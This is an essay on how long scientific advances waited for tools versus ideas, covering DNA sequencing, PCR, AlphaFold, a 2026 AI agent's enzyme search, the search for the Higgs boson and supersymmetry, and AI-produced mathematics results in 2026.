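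Why Evolution Is True's *Cobb and Comfort on Rosalind Franklin’s contributions* (2023) notes that *Nature* published the model on 25 April with two papers from King's, one by Wilkins, Alec Stokes and Herbert Wilson and one by Franklin and Gosling. The University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin’s contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023) reports that Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort see Franklin as an equal contributor, based partly on an overlooked letter and an unpublished news article, both from 1953. Many other accounts treat the moment when Watson saw the photograph as decisive. Franklin's notebooks show that by late February she had concluded that both forms of DNA have two strands, though she had not found the base pairing.

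If the enabling date is May 1952, the thinking gap is about ten months. It could be as long as 21 months, because Elwin Beighton took a similar photograph at Leeds in 1951, but William Astbury, the head of his laboratory, never followed it up. Either way, this was a tool-driven advance, as Dyson thought, although the last step was an idea that required no equipment except cardboard.

In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested the copying mechanism for DNA, five years after it was proposed. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen and then switched them to the ordinary form. After one round of copying, all the DNA had an intermediate weight, as it should if each new molecule keeps one old strand. Crystallographers did not see a full turn of the double helix in atomic detail until about 1980, because they first needed chemists who could make short, identical pieces of DNA that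 would form crystals.

### Reading the bases in order

The double helix gave biologists a reason to determine the order of the bases in DNA, but they had no method for doing so. In 1977 Frederick Sanger, also in Cambridge, published the method that most laboratories adopted. It uses DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA in cells. The enzyme starts from a *primer*, a short strand attached to the strand being copied, and adds nucleotides one at a time to the end of the primer.

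Sanger mixed in a small amount of an altered nucleotide. *The sequence of sequencers* explains that this nucleotide lacks the chemical group to which the next one would attach, so the copy ends wherever the enzyme happens to use it. *Stepping stones in DNA sequencing* describes the early form of the method, which required four separate reactions. Each contained all four normal nucleotides and an altered version of one of them.

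Suppose the copy should read TGCAAG after the primer. In the tube with altered A, some copies stop at the fourth or fifth base. With altered G, some stop at the second or sixth, with altered T at the first, and with altered C at the third. Sanger heated the mixtures to free the copies and used an electric current to pull them through four lanes of a gel. Short strands move faster than long ones, and a good gel can separate strands that differ by one nucleotide. A radioactive label in the copies left dark bands on film. Reading the bands from the shortest strand to the longest, and noting the lane of each, gives T, G, C, A, A, G.

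The altered nucleotide has to be scarce. If it stops 1 per cent of the copies that reach each A, the band for the hundredth A is still 37 per cent as strong as the band for the first. If it stops 10 per cent, the hundredth band is about 0.003 per cent as strong, which is too faint to see.

Much of this was available before 1977. Arthur Kornberg had isolated DNA polymerase in 1956, and in 1969 his group reported that an altered nucleotide of this sort stops a growing chain. The idea therefore lagged the tools by eight years at most, and probably by less, because gels that could separate strands differing in length by one nucleotide came into use only in the 1970s. Allan Maxam and Walter Gilbert published a different method in the same year as Sanger. *The evolution of next-generation sequencing technologies* describes how they used chemicals to break DNA at particular bases. They too sorted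 the pieces on a gel. As with the first stellar parallaxes, the close timing suggests that both groups had been waiting for the same tool.

In 1986 Leroy Hood's group in California replaced the radioactive label with four coloured dyes, one for each base, so that a laser could read a single lane automatically. Thin tubes later replaced the slabs of gel. According to *Impact of Nucleic Acid Sequencing on Viroid Biology*, such machines can read about 1,000 bases at a time with 99.99 per cent accuracy. The Human Genome Project relied on them to read most of the 3 billion bases in a human genome. The project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. About 8 per cent of the genome, mostly long repeats, remained unread until 2022, when researchers completed the sequence using newer machines that read much longer pieces.

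### What became possible as the price fell

Another kind of machine, which became common around 2008, sequences millions of fragments at once. The fragments sit on a glass surface, and the machine adds to each one a coloured nucleotide that blocks further growth. A camera records the colours, a chemical removes the dye and the block, and the cycle repeats.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracks the cost of sequencing a genome at the centres it funds. It assumes that, to assemble a good genome, Sanger machines must read each position six times on average, and the later machines with the shortest reads thirty times. The later machines therefore have to read 90 billion bases per genome instead of 18 billion, but each base is so much cheaper to read that the cost per genome still fell from $7.1 million in October 2007 to about $340,000 a year later. DataHub's *Genome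 Sequencing Costs*, which reproduces the institute's series, shows an overall fall from $95 million in 2001 to around $500.

| Date | NHGRI cost per human genome | Work that was becoming practical |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | One reference genome for a species |
| October 2008 | $340,000 | Comparing a patient's tumour with their healthy cells |
| January 2010 | $47,000 | Reading ancient human genomes |
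| May 2022 | $525 | Reading the genomes of half a million volunteers |

These figures leave out the cost of developing the machines and most of the cost of analysing the results. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, explains that the institute collected them to manage its own programmes. The figures are a good guide to when a project became affordable, but not to its full cost.

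In 2008 a group at Washington University in St Louis sequenced the genome of a woman with leukaemia from both her cancer cells and her skin. They found ten genes that had mutated in the cancer, eight of which nobody had connected with the disease. Sequencing both genomes would have cost about $190 million at 2001 prices.

Studying ancient DNA required even more sequencing, because over 95 per cent of the DNA in a typical Neanderthal bone comes from microbes. Anthropologists had argued for decades, mostly from the shapes of bones, about whether Neanderthals and modern humans had children together. A draft Neanderthal genome published in 2010 showed that they had, and that people outside Africa get 1 to 4 per cent of their ancestry from Neanderthals, a figure that could not have been worked out from the shapes of bones.

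Some findings depend on reading the DNA of many people. A 2021 study of about 645,000 people sequenced the protein-coding part of the genome, which makes up 1 to 2 per cent of it. Those with one broken copy of the gene *GPR75* weighed about 5 kilograms less on average. Only about 4 people in 10,000 have a broken copy, so a study of 1,000 people would probably have included none.

### PCR, a tool that was mostly an idea

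The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to study. The ingredients are the DNA, nucleotides, DNA polymerase and two primers, which attach to opposite strands at the two ends of the stretch. Heating the mixture to about 95°C separates the strands. Cooling it to about 55°C lets the primers attach, and at about 72°C the polymerase extends them. Each new strand includes the place where the other primer attaches, so it can serve as a template in the next cycle.

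If a fraction *E* of the molecules is copied in each cycle, *N* molecules become

N(1 + E)ⁿ

after *n* cycles. With perfect copying, thirty cycles turn one molecule into about 1.07 billion. With *E* at 0.9 they yield about 230 million, which is still plenty. Copies made directly from the original strands run on past the far end of the chosen stretch, but only two of these appear per cycle. After thirty cycles there are 60 of them among some 2 billion strands, and nearly all the rest have exactly the right length.

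Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian company Cetus, thought of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) in 1983 while driving to his cabin. By 1970 biochemists already had the polymerase, knew that heating separates DNA strands and cooling lets them rejoin, and could make short primers. In 1971 Kjell Kleppe, Har Gobind Khorana and colleagues described the procedure, proposing to use two primers, separate the strands after each round of copying, add fresh enzyme and repeat. They did not report carrying out repeated cycles, and hardly anyone took up the suggestion. Twenty years later the chemical company DuPont cited this work to challenge the PCR patents, but a jury upheld them.

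Counting from 1970, the thinking gap is 13 years. But Khorana's laboratory was one of very few that could make primers at the time, and making them took months of skilled work. Machines that could make them in about a day arrived only in the early 1980s. Designing primers also requires knowing the sequence at both ends of the stretch to be copied, and few sequences were known before 1977. Someone who had pursued Kleppe's idea in 1972 would have found few uses for it. A gap of about six years, from Sanger's method to Mullis, seems fairer to me than 13, and it shrinks to two or three if machine-made primers were essential.

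The first experiments at Cetus used an enzyme that the heat destroyed, so someone had to add more in every cycle. The company's researchers solved this with Taq polymerase, which survives near-boiling temperatures and comes from a bacterium that lives in a Yellowstone hot spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) lists this bacterium among several natural oddities that led to major biological tools. Biochemists had purified the enzyme in 1976, seven years before anyone had this use for it.

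### AlphaFold and the structures it learned from

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's sequence largely determines its shape. In principle, someone could calculate the shape from the sequence and the laws of physics. For most proteins nobody managed to do this, and experimenters kept solving structures one at a time, mainly with X-rays.

AlphaFold 2, an AI system that the company DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts most of these shapes well. A contest that year tested prediction methods on proteins whose structures experimenters had solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom.

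DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven. AlphaFold also compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together, so the comparison helps show which parts are close to each other. Accuracy drops sharply for proteins with fewer than about thirty known relatives. AlphaFold therefore depends on cheap sequencing as well as on decades of crystallography.

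AlphaFold may not have needed all those decades of measured structures. A group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University retrained a copy of it on only 10,000 protein chains, about the number of structures the Protein Data Bank held by 1999, and it did almost as well as with the full set. Measured structures were indispensable, but in the twenty years before AlphaFold, researchers may have lacked sequences, computing power and ideas about how to design the system, rather than more structures.

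### The enzyme search of 2026

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had made a discovery in stored DNA sequences. Anthropic had run copies of Claude as *agents*, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and asked them to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read (Constantin 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*).

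One AI agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why an ordinary search could have missed the repeats. Standard programs sort sequences by features chosen beforehand, so they overlook oddities that nobody thought to list. Human experts can spot such oddities, but there are too few experts to look through databases that double in size every four years.

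The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists found that cells copy the repeats into separate short RNAs. In data others had already published, these short RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. This is good evidence that the repeats have a function. But the team had not shown that the enzyme is active, and in early October nobody knew what the system was for.

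Who found the repeats first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known of the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this but had shared unpublished work with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre told CNN that he was not alleging deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied. If he is right about the dates, the agents brought the observation forward by less time than the announcement suggests, though they still made it in under a day.

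Several biologists objected to the word "discovery". According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), one of them, Lucas Harrington, argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports him up to a point. Yoshizumi Ishino's group in Osaka came across its repeats in 1987, while sequencing a gene for another purpose. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica worked out their likely function without a new experiment. He searched databases for matches to about 4,500 of the sequences that lie between the repeats, and found that some matched viruses. In 2005 he proposed that bacteria keep these sequences as a defence against later infection.

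Only 88 of the 4,500 sequences matched anything known, because biologists had sequenced so few viruses. In 1987, even a faster thinker would have had almost nothing in the databases to compare them with. Researchers at the food company Danisco tested Mojica's idea in 2007 by infecting yogurt bacteria with viruses. The surviving bacteria had added pieces of viral DNA between their repeats, and removing those pieces made them vulnerable again. In 2012, biochemists showed that they could direct a CRISPR enzyme to cut DNA at a place of their choosing.

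## Particle accelerators and the Standard Model

Particle physicists have sometimes waited decades for a single machine, costing billions, to test an idea, whereas a biology laboratory can buy a sequencing machine. By the mid-1970s theorists had assembled the *Standard Model*, a set of equations that describes the 25 elementary particles known today and all the forces between them except gravity. Experimenters did not find the last of those particles, the Higgs boson, until 2012.

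### How an accelerator makes new particles

An accelerator speeds up charged particles with electric fields and steers them with magnets. Physicists measure the particles' energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing a gap of one volt. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with protons of 400,000 eV, as *Introduction to Particle Accelerators and their Limitations* (2017) recounts. They accelerated the protons with one very large voltage, while Ernest Lawrence's *cyclotron* at Berkeley used a smaller one repeatedly. In a cyclotron, a magnet bends the protons' path so that they cross the same gap many times, and the voltage reverses in step with them so that every crossing adds energy.

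Protons in a cyclotron spiral outward as they gain energy, so the magnet has to cover the whole disc. In a *synchrotron*, the magnets grow stronger as the particles speed up, which keeps the particles on one ring, and the builders need magnets only along that ring. The greatest momentum a ring can hold is

p = 0.3BR,

with *p* in billions of electronvolts (GeV) divided by the speed of light, the magnetic field *B* in tesla and the bending radius *R* in metres. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, has magnets designed for 8.3 tesla and a bending radius of 2,800 metres, which gives about 7,000 GeV. Ordinary iron magnets reach about 2 tesla, and with those the ring would have to be over 100 kilometres around instead of 27.

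By Einstein's relation *E* = *mc*², a collision can create a particle of mass *m* only if it has at least *mc*² of energy to spare. A proton's mass corresponds to 0.94 GeV. An antiproton, its negatively charged counterpart, appears only together with a new proton or neutron, so making one costs about 1.9 GeV. A beam that strikes protons at rest needs far more than that, because momentum is conserved and whatever comes out must keep moving forward. If a beam proton has total energy *E*, the energy *W* available in the collision is given by

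W² = 2(mc²)² + 2mc²E.

*W* must be at least 4*mc*² to account for the two original protons and the new pair, so *E* must be at least 7*mc*². The proton already has *mc*² at rest, so the accelerator must supply at least 6*mc*², or 5.6 GeV. If two beams met head-on, each proton would need only 0.94 GeV of kinetic energy.

The advantage of colliding beams over fixed targets grows with energy. To match a 13,000 GeV (13 TeV) collision at the LHC, a beam hitting a fixed target would need about 90,000 TeV. But the quarks and gluons in each proton share its energy. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, puts the energy available for making new particles at only about a tenth of the total, though rare collisions offer more.

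Lawrence's first practical cyclotron was 32 centimetres across and accelerated protons to 1.22 million eV in January 1932, according to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018). His laboratory's Bevatron reached about 6 GeV in the 1950s. At CERN, the first machine to collide two proton beams reached 64 GeV in the 1970s, and its successor collided protons with antiprotons at 540 GeV. The Tevatron, near Chicago, reached almost 2 TeV. The LHC started high-energy collisions at 7 TeV in 2010 and reached 13.6 TeV in 2022. Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, convert such figures to the beam energy needed to match them on a fixed target, and find that it rose about 33-fold per decade over six decades. Much of this rise came from building bigger machines, but designs also improved, and the cost per unit of collision energy fell 200-fold between CERN's 1959 accelerator and the LHC.

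### Predicted particles and surprises

| Particle | Mass (GeV) | Predicted | Found | Testing gap | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.106 | No | 1936 | None | Cosmic rays |
| Strange particles | 0.5 and up | No | 1947 | None | Cosmic rays |
| Antiproton | 0.94 | 1931 | 1955 | 24 years | Bevatron |
| J/psi | 3.1 | Its charm quark, 1970 | 1974 | 4 years, if charm counts | Brookhaven and Stanford |
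| Tau | 1.8 | No | 1975 | None | Stanford |
| W and Z | 80 and 91 | 1967 | 1983 | 16 years | CERN |
| Top quark | 173 | 1973 | 1995 | 22 years | Tevatron |
| Higgs boson | 125 | 1964 | 2012 | 48 years | LHC |

Paul Dirac's equation for the electron, published in 1928, implied that the electron has a positive counterpart. In 1931 he suggested that the proton has a negative counterpart, the antiproton. Carl Anderson found the positive electron in 1932 in cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Making an antiproton takes about two thousand times as much energy as making a positive electron. Berkeley Lab says that Lawrence and his colleague Edwin McMillan made sure the Bevatron would have enough energy to make antiprotons.

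Chamberlain, Segrè and colleagues (1955) point out in *Observation of Antiprotons* that the proton's magnetism did not fit Dirac's simple equation, so one could doubt whether his theory applied to the proton and whether antiprotons existed. The team had to pick out one antiproton among 44,000 lighter particles of the same momentum. The antiprotons were slower, taking 51 billionths of a second to cover 12 metres, while the lighter particles took 40. The team had counted sixty antiprotons by the time of the paper.

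The W and Z particles carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. The wait to detect them was fairly short thanks to a good idea for a machine. In 1976 Carlo Rubbia and two colleagues proposed turning an existing accelerator into a collider of protons and antiprotons. The collider needed dense bunches of antiprotons, and Simon van der Meer at CERN had a way to make them. In his method, a sensor measures how far the particles stray on average and sends a signal across the ring to correct them. He thought of it in 1968 but did not publish it until 1972. According to CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008), tests on an electron machine suggested that the collider could never work. Faster thinking can therefore sometimes shorten the wait to test a prediction, because a better design can make the instrument available sooner.

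Physicists found most of the unexpected particles with cheaper equipment. Carl Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer used a cloud chamber and a magnet to find the muon, which resembles an electron but is 207 times as heavy. No theory had predicted the muon, but in 1935 Hideki Yukawa had predicted a particle of similar mass to explain what holds nuclei together, and for about ten years many physicists took the muon for Yukawa's particle. The strange particles first appeared as V-shaped tracks in two cloud-chamber photographs that George Rochester and Clifford Butler published in 1947. They lived far longer than theorists could explain, and physicists had no workable classification for them until 1953.

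The J/psi consists of a charm quark and its antiparticle. Two teams announced it in November 1974 without having set out to find it, though theorists already had good reasons to expect charm. The Italian collider Adone had been running since 1969 with a design limit of 3.0 GeV, just below the J/psi's mass of 3.1 GeV. When its operators heard the news, they pushed the machine slightly past its limit and saw the particle within days. If physicists had guessed the mass correctly, they could have found the particle several years earlier. The next year, Martin Perl's group at the Stanford collider found the tau, a still heavier relative of the electron. Perl had been hoping for such a particle, though no accepted theory required one.

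The table makes theorists look more reliable than they were, because it leaves out predictions that failed. For example, a 1974 theory that unified three of the forces predicted that protons slowly decay. In the 1980s, physicists monitored thousands of tonnes of water underground and did not see protons decaying at the predicted rate.

### The Higgs boson's 48 years

The weak force has a very short range, so the particles carrying it must be heavy, but the symmetry that made the equations work seemed to require them to have no mass. In 1964 Robert Brout and François Englert in Brussels, Peter Higgs in Edinburgh, and Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble in London published solutions within months of one another. They proposed a field that fills space and gives the carriers their mass. Ellis, Gaillard and Nanopoulos (2015), in *An Updated Historical Profile of the Higgs Boson*, add two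 Soviet students, Alexander Migdal and Alexander Polyakov, who reached similar results in 1965 but could not publish until 1966 because senior academicians were sceptical. Only Higgs's second paper explicitly mentioned the new massive particle, a ripple in the field. Because so many people had the idea at about the same time, a faster thinker could hardly have reached it much sooner.

The particle's mass is

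m = v√(2λ),

where *v*, the strength of the field, is 246 GeV and follows from the known strength of the weak force. The other quantity, λ, measures how strongly the field acts on itself, and nothing in the theory fixes it. Theorists therefore knew what to look for but not how heavy it was.

| Period | Main work | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1975 | Theory needed to know what to look for | 11 |
| 1975–1984 | Testing the rest of the theory; developing colliders and magnets | 9 |
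| 1984–1994 | Designing the LHC and getting it approved | 10 |
| 1994–2008 | Building it | 14 |
| 2008–2010 | Repairs after an accident | 2 |
| 2010–2012 | Collecting and analysing collisions | 2 |

Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam built the Higgs field into a theory of the weak force in 1967, but most physicists ignored it until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft showed that such theories give finite answers. In 1975 Ellis and colleagues published the first systematic account of how the Higgs boson might appear in experiments. They apologised to experimenters for having no idea of its mass and advised against big searches. *Theoretical Summary Lecture for Higgs Hunting 2012* (2012) lists later steps, including a 1987 analysis of the decays that eventually revealed the particle.

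Faster thinking could have shortened the first eleven years considerably, but it would not have brought the discovery forward by as much. The Tevatron, the first large accelerator with superconducting magnets, started up only in 1983. The LHC needed 1,232 stronger ones, cooled to 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, and according to CERN Courier, production of the cable for them set the final schedule. Money was also a constraint when CERN's member states approved the LHC in December 1994. The budget was so tight that the laboratory had to propose building it in two stages, a plan it dropped after 1996. The Independent reported at the time that construction would take 14 years, which it did. Nobody can say exactly how many of those years more money would have saved.

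CERN came close to finding the Higgs boson earlier with LEP, an electron collider that occupied the same tunnel until 2000. LEP would have made the Higgs together with a Z boson, which takes 216 GeV (125 for the Higgs and 91 for the Z), but it reached about 206 GeV. Ellis and colleagues say that making up the difference would have required substantial extra investment in accelerating equipment during the 1990s.

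American physicists had meanwhile chosen a much larger machine. The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas was to have an 87-kilometre ring and an energy of 40 TeV. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the country had spent about $2 billion. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), written within days of the vote, lists the rising cost first among the reasons. Riordan also cites the end of the Cold War, the lack of foreign money, and friction between physicists and engineers from the defence industry. He concludes that the project was too big for any one country.

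According to Riordan, the choice of 40 TeV was largely political, because a smaller American machine would have been too much like the one Europe was planning. The choice also reflected a gap in theory. The Higgs might have been very heavy, so planners wanted enough energy to find it at any plausible mass, and few people appreciated before the late 1980s that it could be as light as 125 GeV. Riordan thinks that a 20 TeV collider, or even an upgraded 6 TeV machine proposed in 1988, would probably have found the Higgs long before 2012. Better theory might have justified a cheaper machine, but much of the evidence for a light Higgs came from LEP's measurements and the mass of the top quark, which the Americans did not have when they settled on their design.

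Physicists spent the last two years of the wait for the Higgs boson collecting data. Fewer than one in a trillion proton collisions produces a Higgs that decays in one of the ways they used to detect it. By July 2012 roughly a thousand trillion collisions had taken place in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so there were at most about a thousand useful Higgs bosons to find in each.

### The search for supersymmetry

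The Higgs boson's mass is sensitive to any much heavier particles. If some exist near 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity should show quantum effects, their contributions to the square of the Higgs mass have to cancel to more than thirty decimal places to leave a mass of 125 GeV. Physicists call this the *hierarchy problem*, and they call the expectation that nature avoids such coincidences *naturalness*. *Supersymmetry* would solve the problem by giving every known particle a partner whose contribution cancels its own. The cancellation works well only if the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs, which should have put them within the LHC's reach. According to *Perspectives and Questions* (2025), some optimists expected the first eight minutes of collisions to be enough to find them.

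In most versions of supersymmetry, the lightest partner particle is stable and leaves the detector unseen, so experimenters look for collisions in which the sideways momentum of the visible particles does not balance. They have found no convincing sign of supersymmetry. *Search for direct pair production of top squarks* (2026), from CERN's ATLAS team, rules out partners of the top quark up to 1,060 GeV, about six times the top quark's mass. *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states* (2026), from the rival CMS team, excludes partners of the electron and muon up to 700 GeV. Sekmen's *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) reports limits for partners of the gluon that reach 2,460 GeV in one model.

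In other versions, the lightest partner decays, so there is no invisible particle to look for. *Search for new physics using single-lepton events* (2026) excludes gluon partners up to 1,890 GeV in one such version. New particles too heavy to produce could also change the rates of rare decays. In *Evidence for the decay B⁰ → μ⁺μ⁻*, Zuo (2026) reports the first evidence from a single experiment for this decay, which should occur about once in ten billion B⁰ decays under the Standard Model. The measured rate agrees with the model.

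The quoted limits are best cases that hold in simplified models assuming particular decays, and they weaken when the partners have nearly equal masses. Sekmen notes that partners of the Higgs could still be lighter than 1,000 GeV. Much of the data also awaits analysis. The LHC stopped colliding particles on 14 June 2026, and CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons* says that it will return in 2030 with a higher collision rate. The ATLAS search used nothing recorded after 2023, and the CMS search for electron and muon partners, which came out in November 2026, used collisions from 2016 to 2018. Earlier searches had already tested many of the same possibilities, but a faint signal could have gone unnoticed in those data for eight years, and faster analysis would have found it sooner.

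### Theory without new data

Physicists disagree about what the failure to find new particles implies about the theorists who predicted them. In 2012 Mikhail Shifman asked how anyone could guess something about nature without guidance from experiment. Wolchover (2026), in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, quotes him and Adam Falkowski, who sees no hint that the next collider would find anything. A contributor to *Particle Theory and Theoretical Cosmology* (2025) instead blames naturalness, the theorists' guiding principle. On this view, naturalness misled the field into spending about fifty years on a problem that did not exist, because the Standard Model does not allow anyone to calculate particle masses from first principles.

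If Shifman is right, faster thinking would only have made theorists run out of evidence sooner. If naturalness was a mistake, clearer thinking could have saved them decades of work, though it would not have shown them which particles to look for instead.

Theorists had reasons to trust naturalness. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used a related argument to estimate the mass of the charm quark, shortly before the J/psi was discovered. Simple versions of supersymmetry also predicted that the Higgs would weigh no more than about 130 GeV, and its measured mass is within that limit. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) treats naturalness's failure at the LHC as an ordinary scientific outcome, in which data contradicted a reasonable expectation, and argues that the talk of crisis shows that people had trusted the principle too much.

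Other replies defend the work since 2012. *What is the Hierarchy Problem?* (2025) argues that revolutionary ideas are not yet necessary. *Perspectives and Questions* says that each failed search gives theorists new guidance, and mentions 79 new composite particles found at the LHC. The point about guidance is fair, and *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) reports that theorists have moved from supersymmetry and string theory toward less elegant models that the LHC can test. The 79 particles are weaker evidence, since they are new combinations of quarks already in the Standard Model. Matt Strassler, whom Wolchover interviewed, thinks the data may still contain light, elusive particles that searches have missed.

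Without new particles to explain, theorists have calculated the Standard Model's predictions more precisely and found unexpected geometric patterns in its equations, which Falkowski now studies. They have also produced a good deal of mathematics. But no theory of physics beyond the Standard Model has passed an experimental test in fifty years. The one firmly established change to the original model is that neutrinos have mass, which physicists accepted after measurements in underground detectors from 1998 onward.

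Jared Kaplan, a former physicist who co-founded Anthropic, told Wolchover that there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years. He considers ten-year plans for colliders irrelevant because AI would be building the machine by then. Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, doubts this and says that chatbots are making students worse at physics. If Kaplan is right, good candidate theories might soon be plentiful, but a new collider would still have to be built. CERN's preferred next machine would be 91 kilometres around, and Physics World gives its cost as $18 billion. CERN's member states will not commit the money before 2028. Under present plans, the machine would not collide protons until toward the end of the century, when it would do so at about seven times the LHC's energy.

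## Mathematics, where no instrument is needed

A mathematician with a new idea can start work on it the same day, whereas particle physicists may wait until late in the century for their next proton collider. Finding out whether a theorem is true requires no observations, so its enabling date is roughly when someone could first have stated the question. Almost all of the delay after that is a thinking gap. If faster thinking brings results quickly in any field, it should do so in mathematics.

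### Non-Euclidean geometry and the four-colour theorem

Euclid, writing around 300 BC, built his geometry on a few assumptions. One is equivalent to saying that exactly one line passes through any point not on a given straight line without ever meeting that line. This seemed less obvious than the other assumptions, and for two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove it from the others. In 1733 the Italian priest Girolamo Saccheri supposed instead that many such lines exist, hoping to reach a contradiction. He derived a long series of correct theorems about a new geometry, then rejected that geometry as contrary to the nature of straight lines. Nikolai Lobachevsky published it as a geometry in its own right in 1829, and János Bolyai did so independently in 1832.

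In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that the new geometry is as free of contradictions as Euclid's. A simple version of his argument treats the inside of a circle as the whole plane and the circle's chords as lines. Through any point not on a given chord, many other chords pass without meeting it. With a suitable rule for measuring lengths and angles, which puts the edge of the circle infinitely far away, Euclid's other assumptions all hold, so nobody could ever have proved the assumption about parallels from the rest.

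A Greek geometer could have drawn that circle, though the rule for lengths would have been hard to find without later algebra. The thinking gap from Euclid to Lobachevsky is about 2,100 years, but faster thinking alone probably would not have closed it. Most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove something unprovable, and if they had thought faster with the same conviction, they might only have failed sooner. Saccheri had many of the necessary theorems a century before Lobachevsky, but gave up because of what he believed about straight lines.

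The four-colour theorem has the best-known proof that did need a machine. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Francis Guthrie, a former student at University College London, raised the question in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken answered it at the University of Illinois in 1976. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which would have to appear in that map. They then showed that none of them can, because for each arrangement they could simplify the map, colour the simpler map with four colours and adapt the result to the original.

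To check an arrangement of countries for their proof of the four-colour theorem, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had to consider the ways of colouring the ring of countries around it. A ring of fourteen has 199,291 essentially different colourings. The work took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and Heinrich Heesch, who had developed the method in Germany, had been unable to get enough. The computer was a tool, but it only calculated quickly, whereas a telescope gives its users new facts about the world. Someone who could calculate a million times faster than other people would have needed only paper, so the proof is an early example of what faster thinking can do.

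### The results of 2026

Machines did much more of the reasoning in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the change to May, when an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known question about distances between points. In October the company released hundreds of results at once. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

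Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes the puzzle with switches. Each rule on a list names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find a setting of all the switches that satisfies every rule, or show that none exists. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. The best methods before 2026 avoided trying them all, but the work still grew by a factor of about 1.3 with each switch. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis that some such factor greater than 1 is unavoidable. Researchers used it for 27 years to argue that many other problems are hard.

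For *n* switches and *m* rules, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where O stands for a quantity that stays within a constant multiple of what follows it. The second exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so the average factor per switch sinks toward 1. Anthropic posted a refutation of its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, soon posted simpler proofs.

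Nobody could have refuted the hypothesis by timing programs. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the new method is slower than the old ones on every puzzle that a computer could store. Only reasoning could show that it is faster on large enough puzzles.

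The second result from OpenAI concerns the multiplication of square matrices (grids of numbers). With the method taught in schools, doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by 8. Volker Strassen reduced this factor to 7 in 1969, and others slowly brought it down to about 5.2. Many researchers expected it to reach 4, the lowest value possible, since a grid twice as wide has four times as many entries to write down. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes how the company published a faster method in October and, on 24 November, a proof that no method can do better. For very large grids of width *n*, the work grows as n^(9/4), so doubling the width multiplies it by about 4.76. The proof settled a question that had been open for 57 years and ruled out the expected factor of 4.

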